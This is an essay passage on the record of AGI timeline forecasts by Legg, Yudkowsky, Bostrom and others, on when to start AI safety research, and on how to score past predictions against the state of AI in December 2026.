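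Jones (2025) makes a similar calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* without counting the value of future generations. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year each. This is the most it would be worth spending to remove the risk completely. Like Salamon, Jones still needs to know how much spending would reduce the risk.

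### A safety programme that takes twenty years

Suppose that making AI safe takes twenty years of research, and that the research is useless unless it is complete when human-level AI arrives. A programme that started at the beginning of 2010 would finish at the beginning of 2030. The log-normal curve fitted to Legg's 2009 forecast, with a median 16.9 years after the start of 2010 and a σ of 0.35, gives a chance of about 32% that human-level AI will not have arrived by then. If the programme started in 2020 and ended in 2040, the chance would be about 5%.

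The table repeats the calculation for Legg's less confident 2011 answers and for a much later and wider curve, with a σ of 1 and a median at the start of 2080, close to Shulman's. This curve gives a 10% chance of AI by 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2260.

| Forecast | In time if begun in 2010 | In time if begun in 2020 | Cost of waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 (median end of 2026, σ 0.35) | 32% | 5% | 27 points |
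| Legg, 2011 (median 2028, σ 0.63) | 43% | 21% | 22 points |
| Late and wide (median 2080, σ 1) | 89% | 80% | 9 points |

Starting earlier lowers the chance of being too late on every curve. A one-year delay raises that chance by the probability that AI arrives in the year when the programme would otherwise have finished. In 2010 that was about five percentage points on Legg's first curve and just under one on the late curve. Even on the late curve, waiting until 2020 nearly doubles the chance of being too late, from 11% to 20%.

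The timeline affects what kind of help the programme needs most. On the late curve, a steady programme begun in 2010 would probably succeed. On Legg's first curve, it would probably fail even with a prompt start, so shortening it would matter more. Cutting it to ten years would give it a 93% chance of finishing in time. More money and people could shorten the programme this much only if researchers can do much of the work in parallel, which is doubtful for research that depends on a few deep ideas.

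So Yudkowsky and Shulman could agree on when to start work without sharing a view of when advanced AI would arrive. But they had reason to disagree about almost every later decision, such as whether to train graduate students or look for something that might work within ten years.

### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Ben Goertzel, the Institute's former research director, objected to the reasoning behind its safety work in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published on 29 October 2010. He complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, found no clear argument for its central claim, and had to put one together himself. The argument he reconstructed was that an advanced AGI built without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very fast, that its mind would then probably be one of the great majority of possible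 minds that do not fit with complex and fragile human values, and that humans would not survive.

Goertzel thought this made sense "if you accept the premises", which he did not. He agreed that AGI was risky and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, but he disputed the two uses of "probably". People who build and teach an AI do not choose its mind at random from all possible minds, so the fact that most possible minds would be hostile is weak evidence about the one they end up with. He also named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as well-informed people who rejected the idea, though some LessWrong readers doubted that he was right about Bostrom.

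His objection does more to weaken the Institute's case for telling everyone to stop building AGI until someone has proved it safe than its case for funding research. If each "probably" means 70%, the chance of disaster is 49%. If both steps have only a 20% chance, it is 4%, which would still mean 280 million expected deaths in a world of seven billion. A 4% risk is plenty of reason to pay for research, but a much weaker reason to call for a halt.

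Goertzel also disagreed about how researchers would learn to make AI safe. He wanted to build early AGIs, study how they behave and develop a theory from the results. If he was right, much of the twenty-year programme could not begin until there were systems to study. His approach would work well if AI stayed at the level of a child for ten years, and very badly if it went from there to superintelligence in a few weeks. The two sides were therefore arguing about takeoff speed at least as much as about values.

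### Whether early work could help

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made the related point that work might be too early to be useful. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written after a recorded debate between the two, he named two beliefs behind the Singularitarian position, that the Singularity is near and that what people do now has "even a fighting chance" of affecting it in predictable ways. Of the two, the argument for starting early because the work takes a long time needs only the second. Someone in 1800 who worried about air traffic accidents could have started work immediately and achieved nothing.

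Luke Muehlhauser answered the objection with a comparison to autopilots, in a conversation about the Institute's strategy that Open Philanthropy (2013) published. Engineers who write safety-critical software need guarantees about how it will behave, so they use a very different architecture from the one they would choose if they only wanted something that worked with little effort. He expected the fastest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge", which would be hard to make safe afterwards. The comparison supports starting safety work before the design is fixed, but autopilot engineers know what an aircraft is and what their software has to do, while in 2013 nobody knew what an AGI would look like.

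In the twenty-year example, early work can be quite inefficient and still be worth doing, provided that some of it lasts. Starting in 2020 rather than 2010 delays completion unless the extra knowledge gained by then shortens the programme by a full ten years. Suppose half the work done before 2020 is wasted, so that ten years of it achieve what five years would later. A programme begun in 2010 then finishes in 2035. On Legg's first curve, it has a 13% chance of finishing in time, compared with 5% for a programme begun in 2020.

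### Four salaries and half a million dollars

Very few people were working on AI safety. In its August 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute described itself as the only organization dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also studied these risks, among other subjects.

When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the Institute that February, it had four full-time employees with salaries between $36,000 and $80,000 a year. Three others received room, board and $1,500 a month, and a few visiting fellows received only room and board. The Institute spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky was busy with his books on rationality, so even fewer people were working directly on how to make an AI safe.

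*SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong user's review of the Institute's tax filings, found that a handful of large donors supplied most of the money and that the reserves would not cover a year's expenses. The Singularity Summit, one of the few other sources of income, had only just begun to make a profit. In 2009 the Institute had reported a theft of $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts.

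The Institute told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for more money, which was odd for an organization that thought time was short. It was still preparing for a Friendly AI project, which might cost several million dollars a year once it had the right team. A year or so earlier, Salamon had told a prospective donor that the Institute was strongly limited by money. Perhaps both were true at different times, but by 2011 the Institute seems to have lacked suitable people more than money.

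Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that building a friendly one first would be enormously valuable. His main doubt was whether the Institute's work would help, since he saw few achievements that would impress an outsider. Some supporters had told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this as a "Pascal's Mugging", in which somebody gets your money by promising a prize so vast that its tiny probability no longer seems to matter. The Institute told him that it rejected the argument too, so its case for early work depended on having a real chance of success.

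### Broad timelines in 2026

Nobody has since found a way to tell when to start work on AI safety. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no signal would ever make it socially acceptable to treat AGI as urgent, and that people who think they are waiting for better evidence are often afraid of looking foolish.

By 2026 the dates under discussion were much closer, and the time that might remain had become a reason to continue slow projects. One forecaster that year gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. The forecaster had once decided against writing another book because AI seemed too near. But a book takes about five years to have an effect, and on this forecast there was only a one-in-five chance that AI would arrive sooner, so the project would keep 80% of its expected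 value. The same reasoning applied to founding organizations, training students and starting new fields of research. The forecaster also wanted people to hedge against an early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, but thought that those already working on AI safety might be doing too much of this.

A twenty-year programme begun in 2026 would end in 2046. If the later half of that forecast is log-normal, the programme has about a 38% chance of finishing in time, slightly better than the same programme begun in 2010 had under Legg's 2009 curve.

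One researcher replied that most people should still concentrate on the early dates. They thought there was an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and that early arrival was both more dangerous and easier to plan for, because less of the world would have changed. Work aimed at early dates would also usually remain useful if AI came late, but work that assumed a late date would often be useless if AI came early.

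## How the forecasts compare with the world of December 2026

Many of the years these forecasters named have passed, so anyone can check their forecasts, but the result depends on how the checker counts. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil, whose book had persuaded Legg, with 86% accuracy and linked to a list of Kurzweil's predictions as support. A programmer who later checked that list found 7% of the predictions accurate.

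### Rules for scoring a date

Whether a forecast was right depends on which event its author meant. Legg forecast roughly human-level AGI, Bostrom forecast superintelligence, and Yudkowsky usually forecast the Singularity. A machine that met Legg's definition tomorrow would settle his forecast but not the others. Forecasts of computer speed can come true even if human-level AI never arrives.

Target dates need separate treatment from forecasts, because someone who misses a target has not necessarily misjudged when something would happen. In a short message of 1 September 1999, Yudkowsky forecast that AI researchers would take until 2020 if he wasn't running things, while his own target was to finish by 2005. The forecast's condition held, since he never ran a project that produced such an AI. The 2010 date in his plan was not a forecast, because he wrote that it was not the most likely date.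 *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) likewise presented a Singularity on the afternoon of 8 January 2008 as a hope.

A single outcome can't prove a probability right or wrong, but it does show how much probability the forecaster gave to what happened. One common measure is the log score:

score = log₂(p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who was certain and right scores 0. Even odds score −1, and each further halving of the probability takes off another point.

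In October 2001 Yudkowsky gave a 90% probability to a Singularity between 2005 and 2020. No Singularity had happened by the end of 2020, so he had given the actual outcome 10% at most, and his score is at best log₂(0.1), or about −3.3. Someone who had given even odds would score −1. Under this rule, forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe, without exaggerating.

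### Dates and outcomes

The table shows the main forecasts without the targets. "Missed" means that the last date passed without the event.

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Date or range | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Bostrom | Supercomputer with 10^14 ops | 2004 to 2008 | Right (2005) |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Supercomputer with 10^17 ops | 2015 to 2024 | Right (2018) |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Neuroscience good enough to guide the software | 2012, "a wild guess" | Missed |
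| 1998 | Bostrom | Superintelligence | A case for 2033 or earlier | Open |
| January 1999 | Yudkowsky | Singularity or human extinction | 2025, within 2005 to 2040 | Past its central year, open until 2040 |
| March 1999 | Yudkowsky | Seed AI surpasses humans | 2020 | Missed |
| January 2001 | Yudkowsky | Singularity | 2008, at latest 2020 | Missed |
| 2001 | Singularity Institute | Its own AI passes human level | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
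| October 2001 | Yudkowsky | Singularity | 90% for 2005 to 2020, or to 2025 without an organized drive | Missed |
| January 2002 | Yudkowsky | Singularity | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Missed |
| 2009 | Legg | Supercomputer with 10^18 FLOPS | 2020 | Missed by two years |
| 2009 | Legg | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% for 2018 to 2036 | Open |
| 2011 | Legg | Proto-AGI | End of 2019 | Missed |

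The four misses in 2001 and 2002 should count as one failure, because Yudkowsky and his institute were repeating the same mistake. His forecast of other people's work was better. In March 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass humans, and that September he gave the same year for the first AIs beyond human ability if research continued at its current rate. That date was also wrong, but it was twelve years later than the one he chose once he trusted his own design.

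The March message also predicted a nanotechnological war before 2015 and put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less. No such war happened, because nobody has built the machines to fight it. Humanity's survival is not strong evidence against the second forecast, which allowed up to a 30% chance of it.

Bostrom's predicted date for neuroscience was wrong because nobody in 2012 understood the brain's learning well enough to build a mind from it. But that autumn, a large neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom that led to today's AI. Its designers had trained it with backpropagation, which Bostrom had doubted would scale.

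By the end of 2019, researchers had strong programs for each of the abilities Legg expected of a proto-AGI (vision, hearing, movement and language), but nobody had combined them in one system. DeepMind's Gato, which appeared in 2022, could caption images, chat and control a robot arm, but it could not process audio. Legg's forecast, made eight years ahead, was too early by at least two and a half years.

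### Hardware dates against the TOP500 list

The hardware forecasts are the easiest to check. Since 1993 the TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. The fastest machine passed 10^14 ops on the June 2005 list and 10^17 in June 2018, when the American computer Summit reached 1.2 × 10^17. Both dates fall inside the ranges Bostrom calculated in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. In 2000 he also correctly forecast that machines would reach 10^17 ops before 2019.

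Between December 1997, Bostrom's starting point, and June 2018, supercomputer speeds doubled about every fifteen months, midway between the twelve and eighteen months he had used. He had thought Moore's law would be of little use for predicting the years after 2012, so his later dates were more accurate than his own reasoning gave him grounds to expect.

Legg's forecast was less accurate. In June 2020 the fastest machine on the list, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 4.2 × 10^17, less than half of the 10^18 he had forecast. The American computer Frontier passed 10^18 in June 2022. The leading machine's speed had begun to grow more slowly, doubling only about every 23 months from Summit to El Capitan, the November 2025 leader at 1.8 × 10^18. At that pace the leading machine will not come near the 10^20 that Legg expected before 2030.

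However, the TOP500 test requires calculations accurate to about sixteen digits, and neural networks can learn with far less accuracy. On a version of the test that allows less precise arithmetic, Fugaku reached 1.4 × 10^18 operations a second in 2020, so Legg would have been right by that measure. In 2024 the company xAI assembled 100,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, or about 10^20 in total. Measured by the arithmetic AI uses, Legg's forecast for 2030 arguably came true six years early.

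Bostrom and Moravec both underestimated how much people would spend on AI. Moravec thought nobody would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one artificial mind. Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get machines as fast as the best supercomputers, which implied that they would reach 10^17 operations per second between 2025 and 2034. In May 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a computer with 10,000 graphics processors. If these were the leading model of the time, their combined speed was about 1.5 × 10^17 operations per second in arithmetic accurate to seven digits.

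Moravec's forecast that 10^14 operations a second would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s was nearly exact. In January 2025 Nvidia started selling a graphics card that fast for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Legg was too optimistic about ordinary computers. In a 2009 slide, he forecast that desktop machines would reach 10^15 FLOPS by the early 2020s, ten times the speed of that card.

### Yudkowsky's 1999 range and the 2001 revision

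In January 1999, Yudkowsky gave a range of 2005 to 2040, with 2025 as the central year. This was a better forecast than 2008, the date he replaced it with two years later.

He attached no probabilities to the 1999 range, so comparing the scores requires an assumption. Suppose the probability rises steadily from zero in 2005 to a peak at the start of 2025 and falls back to zero at the start of 2040. The share left after 2026 is then

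(2040 − 2027)² / ((2040 − 2005) × (2040 − 2025)) = 169/525,

or about 32%, which gives a log score of −1.6 for the absence of a Singularity by the end of 2026. The October 2001 forecast scores −3.3 even if Yudkowsky put all of its remaining 10% after 2026. A flat distribution from 2005 to 2040 would score −1.4, so the exact shape makes little difference.

The 1999 range has faced an easier test than this suggests, because it covered both extinction and the Singularity and spanned a very wide period. It could still fail in 2040. Even so, two years of work on his own design made Yudkowsky's forecast worse. He became much more confident without seeing any AI that came close to what he expected.

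More often, forecasters push their dates back with experience. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

One of Yudkowsky's smaller predictions from January 1999 looks better now. He expected software that pools people's recommendations to put heavy stress on society within fifteen years. By 2014 such software chose much of what people read and watched online, though researchers still argue about how much harm it does. The predicted religious riots over altered brains never happened.

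### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now does a large part of the work that these forecasters imagined a human-level machine doing. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026, it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

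METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, by about the autumn of 2027 models will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month of full-time work. In March 2025 METR had put the doubling time at about seven months. In Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, computer speed also doubled at ever shorter intervals, but the fall in METR's estimate doesn't show that the doubling time will keep falling. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and if a model succeeds only half the time, someone still has to notice when it fails.

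On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

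In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used this problem as their example of an insight that nobody could schedule. They were right, since nobody had forecast the month or even the year. But many people on the insight side of the old debate assumed that AI would have to wait for human discoveries, and AI now helps to make discoveries itself. If AI can find some of the ideas that AI research lacks, the search may go faster than the record of human research would suggest.

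### What still counts against arrival

Today's AI is weakest at some of the things people find easiest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people but that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

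An error rate of a few percent matters a great deal in long jobs. If errors are independent, a worker who gets each step right 97% of the time has an 86% chance of getting five steps right and a 22% chance of getting fifty right.

These results are evidence that minimal AGI, as Legg defines it, has not arrived, because an AI that fails even one ordinary task, such as reliably reading a simple picture, would not qualify. In December 2025 Legg named counting the lines in a diagram as a remaining weakness, and the exam's results suggest a weakness in the same area. He also named learning new skills over a long period, which neither the exam nor METR's time horizons directly measure.

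Others set a lower bar, including OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive, who have declared that AGI is already here. If they are right and AGI arrived in 2026, Legg's forecast scores well. The log-normal curve fitted to his 2009 forecast gave that year about 7%, while spreading the probability evenly over a century would have given it 1%. If AGI has not arrived, his forecast still does respectably, since the same curve left about half of its probability for 2027 and later. No other forecast in the table depends so much on how AGI is defined.

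Bostrom's superintelligence is clearly further away. His definition covers practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. His 1998 paper excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they do much worse than a single person in many fields. Today's AI falls short for a similar reason. It is superhuman at some mathematics but unreliable on questions that most people find easy.

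The Singularity that Yudkowsky forecast also requires intelligence greater than human, followed by change too fast for people to direct. AI now helps write and test its successors, but people still decide what to build and pay for the chips. Even if the Singularity had begun in 2026, it would have been too late for the forecasts he made in 2001 and 2002, which had all expired by the end of 2025.

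### Forecasts that remain open

Vinge's range is the next to end, since he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* said that only a disaster was likely to delay the Singularity past 2030. This protects the forecast from looking wrong, because a missed date can be taken as evidence of a catastrophe. But the claim is still testable, because if 2031 begins with no Singularity and civilization intact, the Singularitarians of 2000 were mistaken about how strong their case was.

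Several forecasts were still open in December 2026. Bostrom made a case for superintelligence by 2033, although by 2008 he gave that less than a 50% chance. Legg's 90% range ends in 2036. Yudkowsky's 1999 range and the FAQ's fallback, a Singularity by "brute force", both end in 2040. Yudkowsky's later median was about 2035, and Shulman's was in the 2080s. Both men expected their medians to be off by decades, so no single year could refute either forecast.

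Hanson's forecast of "at least a century" will be wrong if human-level AI arrives sooner, and the progress of the last few years has made that much more likely. Forecasts of such late dates can't yet appear on a list of missed dates, which is one reason these lists consist almost entirely of forecasts of early dates.

### Dates that people recorded wrongly

Some of the failed forecasts attributed to this group were recorded wrongly. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, compiled a list of predictions to illustrate what he called the Maes-Garreau Point, the idea that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just before they would die. He listed Bostrom as predicting the Singularity in 2004, a prediction Bostrom never made. Kelly presumably used the earliest year in which Bostrom thought a supercomputer might reach the lower estimate of the brain's power. Bostrom appears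 wrong by more than twenty years on that list, but his hardware date was right, and the period covered by his case for superintelligence has seven years left.

A LessWrong commenter who knew several people on Kelly's list called their dates "misleading to grossly misleading". Yudkowsky was listed under 2005, the early end of his range. Marvin Minsky was listed under 2070, although he had also said that AI would take between five and 500 years. Robin Hanson's name was misspelled. These errors did not even help Kelly's argument, since Bostrom was 31 in 2004 and Yudkowsky turned 26 in 2005. The commenter proposed writing to living forecasters and asking each for a range of dates with a stated confidence.

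Forecasters who do give probabilities are misreported in similar ways. An online archive of mistaken AI predictions lists Legg's date as 2018 and marks the case as closed, but in his 2011 interview Legg gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by then. Al Fin made a smaller change, reporting that Legg expected computers with 10^18 FLOPS to be commonplace by 2020. Legg had extended a graph of the world's fastest machines. Four computers on the TOP500 list had reached that speed by November 2025.

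It is also often unclear what early forecasters in the wider field predicted. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of famous early predictions. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. People often quote Herbert Simon's 1960 remark that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that needed flexible handling of rough surroundings, so he probably wasn't predicting human-level AI in the modern sense.

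Some forecasts really were optimistic, including Good's date of 1978. But judging a forecaster by a quoted year requires knowing what the year referred to and how likely the forecaster thought that date was.

### Do the old misses matter now?

In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people in the field should give Yudkowsky's probabilities no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. Yudkowsky had recently suggested that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought some people in the field, especially newcomers, were adopting that view because it was his.

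Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had clearly been wrong to predict that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably cause human extinction, and that his own small team could build a superhuman AI by about then. Garfinkel also listed predictions that were still unresolved, including Yudkowsky's expectation in 2008 that a small team could build an AI in a basement with little computing power and that it would then transform the world within weeks. He saw a pattern of dramatic, overconfident claims, and he thought Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with it.

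Several commenters objected to the use of such old examples. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the clear mistakes, and he had since disowned what he wrote in those years. One defender compared the criticism to digging up somebody's high-school essays, and noted that the Institute had called its 2005 to 2020 range "only a guess". The defender read it as a 70% range, not a 90% one. If the other 30% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, the Institute gave 15% to what happened, and its score improves to −2.7. But Yudkowsky put 90% on the same years in an October 2001 message.

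Another commenter replied that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Garfinkel answered that the nanotechnology forecast was not a casual opinion, because Yudkowsky had devoted his career to it and helped found an organization because of it. He also pointed out that old forecasts about distant technology are usually easier to judge than new ones.

A commenter then quoted Yudkowsky's discussion of the 1999 dates in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In the imaginary dialogue there, a character scolds "a certain teenaged futurist" for giving 2020 without a probability distribution. Yudkowsky answers that hardly anybody in 1999 put probabilities on such things, and that the young man was better off being plainly wrong than hiding the same bad reasoning behind a wide, dignified distribution. The commenter took this as an admission of error. As a defence it covers only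 1999, because Yudkowsky was soon giving probabilities that were badly wrong. His plan of January 2000 gave 95% and 65% ranges for nanotechnology, and in 2001 he gave 90% to his dates for the Singularity.

The researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection. He thought a mixed record was the price of working on new questions, and that cautious people look more reliable partly because they rarely make a claim that could fail. He suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving his view of the world substantial weight. For example, suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of a claim and Ngo gives it 10%. Somebody who halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight ends up at

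0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%,

which is about twice Ngo's own figure. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision about funding.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the differences were often far larger. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the risk from AI is below 50%, preventing the pandemic matters in more than half of futures. A donor choosing between the two causes needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

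Ngo and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions, as Garfinkel pointed out. He agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original and denied only that this made his probabilities unusually accurate. The forecasts support that distinction. In 2001 Yudkowsky was one of very few people who took seriously the possibility that machines would rival humans within their lifetimes, and he was right to. But he was also very sure about when it would happen, who would do it and how much computing power they would need, and he was wrong about all three.

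Garfinkel had called his examples cherry-picked, said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, and guessed that there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something. After the discussion, he added a link to his reflections on what the post had got right and wrong. He accepted that his deliberately bland title might have been a mistake, since it could suggest a balanced review, but he stood by including the nanotechnology example.

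### Judging a handful of forecasters

This group made too few forecasts, and its members were too closely connected, for the record to show much about their forecasting skill. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and the people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Legg gave his 2011 answers to Kruel, while Yudkowsky, Bostrom and most of the others belonged to the 1990s circle.

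Forecasts whose dates had passed by 2026 were bound to look bad, because when an event has not yet happened, every past date for it is wrong and every later date is still possible. The number of failed dates therefore shows how many people were optimistic, but gives very little evidence about whether those who named 2035 or 2080 knew any better.

A correct forecast is just as hard to interpret. If twenty forecasters who knew nothing each picked a random decade out of the next ten, the chance that at least one would pick the right decade is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If AGI arrives around 2028, people will remember Legg and rightly credit him for holding the same date for more than twenty-five years, based on an argument about data and computing power that has held up well. But they would be choosing him after the fact, just as they would choose someone else if AGI arrived in 2045.

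A survey taken before the outcome is known avoids part of this problem because it includes the doubters. In 1972, researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said between twenty and fifty, and 42% said more than fifty, which meant after 2022. The last group's forecast has held up so far, but people rarely quote it.
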